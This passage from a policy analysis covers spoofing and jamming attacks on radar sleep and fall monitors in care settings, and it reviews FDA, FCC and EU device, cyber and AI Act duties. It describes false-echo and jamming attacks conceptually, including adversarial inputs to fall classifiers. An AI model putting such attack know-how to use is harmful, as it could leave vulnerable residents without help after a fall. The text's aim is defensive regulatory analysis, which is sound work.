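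An extortionist would have little use for a radio transmitter, because it could threaten only one bedroom at a time and someone would have to carry it there. An attack on a shared platform like the one in Nanjing could affect 1,443 households from anywhere with an internet connection. Staff would probably notice if every sensor stopped reporting and could start phoning residents, but they couldn't visit all the homes in one night. A radio attack is more likely to leave one person without help while every other sensor works normally.

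### Why a real attack could go unnoticed

The radio attacks in the research literature are experiments, so they show what is possible but not how often such attacks happen in practice. Reports of harm would not be a reliable measure of this either, because a successful attack on a care radar would look like an ordinary accident.

A false sleeper produces no alert for anyone to investigate. If staff find a resident alone on the bathroom floor at six in the morning, it looks like an ordinary fall, but the monitoring record shows steady breathing in bed until then. Staff might suspect a faulty sensor or conclude that the resident had only just got up. Unless the system saved the raw radar signal, an engineer might be unable to tell a false echo from a software error.

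Hospitals don't record all falls. Eichenbrenner and colleagues looked for falls in incident reports, patients' notes, radar alerts and thermal recordings that research assistants reviewed. They counted 27.2 per 1,000 patient days, compared with the national rates they cite of 1.5 in Finland and 7.5 in Australia, which depend on staff reports. Patients with delirium fall more often than most, but the researchers attribute much of the difference to under-reporting elsewhere. A ward that misses falls is unlikely to notice a false breathing pattern, which leaves no physical trace.

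The false record could also affect treatment. Doctors who believe a resident fell at 5:50, when the fall actually happened at 1:00, may not test for muscle breakdown or may watch the kidneys less closely. In Cambridge, the time on the floor was unknown for 6 per cent of falls. After a spoofed night, the record would show a wrong time rather than a missing one.

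## Who must secure these devices

A care radar can fall under laws on medical devices, consumer products, radio equipment and AI. Which laws apply depends mainly on what the manufacturer sells the radar for, because radars sold for different uses may have much the same hardware. Most of these laws require the manufacturer to protect software and network connections. None of the main American or European laws expressly requires a radar to withstand a false echo, although the EU's AI Act comes close.

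### Sleep tracker or patient monitor

Google's second-generation Nest Hub, a bedside display, uses 60 GHz radar to track sleep and estimate breathing rate. Google sells it as a consumer product and says the sleep feature is not meant to diagnose or treat disease. The Circadia C300 also uses radar to monitor a person in bed, but the FDA cleared it as a cardiac monitor.

In the United States, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) distinguishes wellness products from medical devices. It treats tracking sleep trends as a wellness use. A low-risk wellness product may display body measurements and suggest that the user see a health professional. It loses its wellness status if it includes "alerts, alarms, or prompts that recommend or require specific clinical action", or if the manufacturer intends it to monitor a disease. A message that someone slept badly this week would fit the wellness category,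 but a warning to a nurse that a patient's breathing has dropped below 8 breaths a minute would make the same sensor a medical device.

The FDA does not enforce its rules on review before sale, manufacturing quality or injury reporting for low-risk wellness products. So if a sleep tracker in this category shows an empty bed as occupied, the agency does not make the company report the error.

Sensors that report only presence or falls are harder to classify. Neither use is on the FDA's list of wellness purposes, which includes sleep, fitness and stress. A sensor that reports only whether a room is occupied may be just a consumer product. A fall is not a disease, but a fall alert is meant to prompt someone to act, so the sensor's classification depends largely on the seller's other claims.

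Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a product also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states in the label, instructions and advertising. The regulation excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Vital-sign monitors belong in class IIb if a change in the reading could mean immediate danger, which is consistent with the Guardian M10's class. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine such a device before it is sold.

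Classifying devices by their intended purpose leaves a gap when people use them for something else. A daughter might buy a sleep display to check on her frail father from another city. If it shows him asleep while he is lying on the bathroom floor, he is no better off than a patient whose medical monitor has been spoofed, but the display's manufacturer had far fewer duties.

### What American law requires of a networked radar

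Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to "cyber devices", which it defines as medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts a device as able to connect if it has a feature such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or even a USB port. Almost any medical radar that sends alerts over a network would qualify.

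The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, supply software updates and provide a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. These duties arise when a company applies to market a device, so they do not cover a wellness product that needs no application.

The guidance makes non-binding recommendations for meeting the duties. Manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. They should also commission penetration tests, in which testers try to exploit weaknesses in the product. These measures protect against forged alerts and altered software.

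Whether the guidance covers a false echo depends on its definition of a threat as an event that could cause harm "through an information system", for example by unauthorised access, changes to information or denial of service. A manufacturer could argue that this definition excludes the attack, because someone who puts a phase-shifting device behind a bed does not break into an information system in the usual sense. The FDA could answer that the radar is itself an information system, that jamming denies its service and that a false echo changes the information it produces. The guidance's definition of cybersecurity supports the manufacturer's argument, because it concerns information that someone stores, accesses or transfers from a device, rather than the signals a sensor measures.

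The FDA also warns that cryptographic checks "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity". A radar could encrypt and sign a reading of 15 breaths a minute from an empty bed, and the receiving computer would correctly accept it as coming from that radar. The FDA advises manufacturers to check that incoming values fall within safe limits, but this reading would pass because 15 breaths a minute is a normal rate.

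The guidance treats electromagnetic compatibility, a device's ability to work near other electrical equipment, as a separate risk from cybersecurity. Compatibility tests expose a device to ordinary disturbances, including radio signals, but not to a signal designed to look like a breathing chest. Cybersecurity tests usually assume an adversary who attacks the software or the network, so both kinds of test can miss spoofing.

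The FDA could still ask for evidence on spoofing, because it has to judge whether a medical device is safe and effective. The guidance describes nursing-station alarm software that lacks encryption against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer's further evidence were inadequate, the agency would probably refuse clearance because "alarm accuracy is essential". The example concerns encryption, but a spoofed signal that imitates a sleeping person also makes an alarm system inaccurate.

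Section 524B also lets the US health secretary add requirements by regulation. The secretary could therefore require spoofing tests without a new Act of Congress, if resistance to false echoes counts as part of being "cybersecure". The section also lets the secretary exempt whole categories of device.

### The jammer ban and the duty to accept interference

American radio law deals with the attacker rather than the radar. Federal law prohibits deliberate interference with authorised radio communications, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treats the sale and use of jammers as illegal, including jammers aimed at police radar. A transmitter that imitates the radar echo from a chest would probably also break the rules on unauthorised radio equipment. A metal plate, an absorbing tag or an actuator under someone's clothes transmits nothing, so these rules hardly apply to it.

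The ban lets the authorities punish an attacker but doesn't make radars more resistant to attack. Most indoor radars operate without a licence, and the FCC's standard notice for such equipment states that the device "must accept any interference received, including interference that may cause undesired operation". The owner therefore cannot demand protection from other lawful users of the band, such as a neighbour with a similar sensor. The notice doesn't stop a manufacturer from designing the radar to recognise interference and report a fault. European rules for short-range radio devices also give users no protection from interference.

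### Four European laws

| EU law | Medical radar | Consumer radar | Duty closest to resisting a false echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Applies | Does not apply | Reduce risks from foreseeable outside influences, including radio interference |
| Cybersecurity rules under the Radio Equipment Directive | Exempt | Apply since August 2025 if it connects to the internet | Avoid harming the network; protect personal data |
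| Cyber Resilience Act | Exempt | Applies mostly from December 2027 | Protect data against unauthorised manipulation |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from August 2028 if it uses AI and needs a notified body | Apply only in some cases | Resist inputs designed to mislead the model |

The Medical Device Regulation is the only one of these laws that mentions radio interference as a danger to the device itself. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from "reasonably foreseeable" outside influences as far as possible. Whether this covers deliberately false echoes depends on whether they are foreseeable. Given the experiments published since 2021, a manufacturer could hardly claim that they are not, but it could still argue that an attack on a particular bedroom is too unlikely to justify special measures.

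The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation so that manufacturers don't have to satisfy two overlapping laws. As a result, a sleep display will have to meet detailed cybersecurity requirements that don't apply to a hospital breathing monitor, which is subject to more general requirements on information security and unauthorised access. Britain's product security rules also exempt medical devices. Since April 2024, they have banned universal default passwords on consumer devices and required sellers to publish how long they will provide security updates. None of these consumer rules addresses what a sensor measures.

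### How close the AI Act comes

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to describing an attack on a sensor. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the systems must also have measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

An adversarial example that makes the model classify a fall as "sitting down" clearly fits this wording. A convincing imitation of a sleeping person is a harder case, because the model correctly recognises breathing in false data and so arguably makes no mistake. The broader phrase about altering outputs could still cover it. But a radar that calculates breathing rate with conventional filters may not count as an AI system at all, so Article 15 might protect a device's fall classifier but not its breathing-rate measurement.

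Most medical radars that use AI will have to comply with the EU's duties for high-risk AI. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says that only devices whose makers may certify them without a notified body are likely to escape the high-risk category. The EU has postponed the duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stand-alone group includes software that prioritises emergency call-outs, so an alarm centre that uses AI to decide which fall gets an ambulance first could have to comply eight months before the radar's manufacturer.

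For consumer radars, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows the definition of a safety component. The provider must intend the AI "to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety" of people or property, and convenience alone is not enough. A fall detector appears to meet this requirement, while a presence sensor that switches off the lights does not. AI that qualifies as a safety component is high-risk only if product law also requires a third party to assess the product.

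Manufacturers wanted medical devices to follow a single set of rules. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry's trade body, MedTech Europe, said it was disappointed that lawmakers had kept medical technology under the high-risk requirements while exempting industrial AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) offers the industry another route. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's annex, so that the Act would apply to them only to a limited extent. For products in that part, the European Union will eventually add requirements corresponding to Article 15 to the laws that govern them. The protection against misleading inputs might therefore survive in medical device law, but nobody can say when it would take effect.

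### Manufacturer, care provider and alarm service

The FDA says manufacturers share responsibility for cybersecurity with healthcare facilities, professionals and patients. Only the manufacturer can change the radar's chirps, detection threshold or trained model. Its risk analysis should therefore cover jamming, false echoes and attacks that hide people from the radar. The manufacturer should also test the device against these attacks and tell buyers which ones it has not tested.

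The guidance allows manufacturers to pass some of the remaining risk to users only if those users have the relevant information and can act on it. A hospital engineer can compare a radar's reading with another monitor's, but a resident with dementia can't be expected to notice an unfamiliar panel on the wall.

The care provider decides how much depends on the radar. In England, care regulations require providers to make sure that their equipment is safe and that staff use it safely. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the systems and report serious incidents to the supplier. A care home should set a maximum time between visits that doesn't depend on the sensor. It can also ask a member of staff to lie on the floor once a month and time how long help takes to arrive. This test would reveal a dead sensor,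 a wrong phone number or an alert that nobody answers, but not a spoofing device that is switched off.

Responsibility for securing the alarm service depends on who runs it. On the Basel ward, the manufacturer's cloud service analysed the radar data. Section 524B covers "related systems", which the FDA takes to include servers under the manufacturer's control, so an American manufacturer that did the same would have to secure the cloud service as well as the sensor. A city platform that receives data from several brands is outside any one manufacturer's control, so the contract has to specify who phones when a sensor stops sending data, how soon, and who has a key to the home. In Nanjing, responders answering a correct alert had to wait for a locksmith.

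Incident reporting works only if somebody connects the injury with the radar. American hospitals and nursing homes must report within ten working days, to both the FDA and the manufacturer, any death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report such serious injuries to the manufacturer. Families have no duty to report either. If an attack made the radar show a resident asleep in bed after a fall, even a conscientious nursing home might record the fall as an ordinary one. It would help if staff asked the manufacturer to save and examine the radar signal whenever they found someone on the floor while the system showed that person in bed.

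### Should spoofing tests be mandatory?

Supporters of a mandatory test can point out that buyers have no other way to learn how a radar responds to a false signal. A care home can check whether a sensor detects a person on the floor, but it has no equipment to imitate a chest's radar reflection at 60 GHz. Manufacturers have little reason to publish poor results. Testing before sale also matters because some defences, such as random changes to the chirp, need support from the radar chip, which a software update can't add to sensors already installed.

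The lack of known attacks is a weak argument against testing. The FDA considers past data unusable for calculating the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident, and recommends judging how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead. If a penetration tester can exploit a weakness, the agency expects real attackers to find it easier over the device's lifetime. This reasoning suits radar spoofing because researchers moved from cables to working prototypes within a few years.

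Opponents have a stronger argument about cost. No common test exists, and a laboratory would need a shielded room to transmit interference lawfully, along with equipment matched to each radar's frequencies and chirps. If a series of tests costs €100,000, it adds €2 per sensor for a company that sells 50,000, but €67 for one that sells 1,500. A small manufacturer might abandon the product, leaving some residents with no fall detector instead of an imperfect one. An abuser or dishonest carer can usually unplug the sensor or dismiss the alert without interfering with the radar, so the money might prevent more harm if manufacturers spent it on fault warnings and access logs.

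A certificate could also mislead buyers. Attackers can adapt to a published test, as Nallabolu and colleagues did after their fake person failed a check for natural variation. A radar working alone may be unable to tell a chest from an actuator that physically moves like one. A rule that required every radar to detect every fake would probably keep all radars off the market, while an easier test might lead a care home to believe it could safely stop its night rounds.

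These objections apply much less to a basic interference test. The tester jams the radar with noise, or blocks its view, and checks whether the system reports a fault or an empty room. This test needs far simpler equipment than an artificial sleeper, and the result matters even if nobody attacks the device, because neighbouring radars and badly placed furniture can cause the same failure. There is therefore a strong case for requiring it for every radar that triggers care alarms.

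Tests with false breathing are easiest to justify for medical monitors and for any radar that a provider wants to use in place of regular checks. Instead of setting a single pass mark, regulators could require manufacturers to publish what the device reported in each test. A hospital that keeps a finger clip on every patient might accept a radar that failed to distinguish a fake chest from a real one, but a service for people who live alone would have reason to add a pressure sensor or choose another product.
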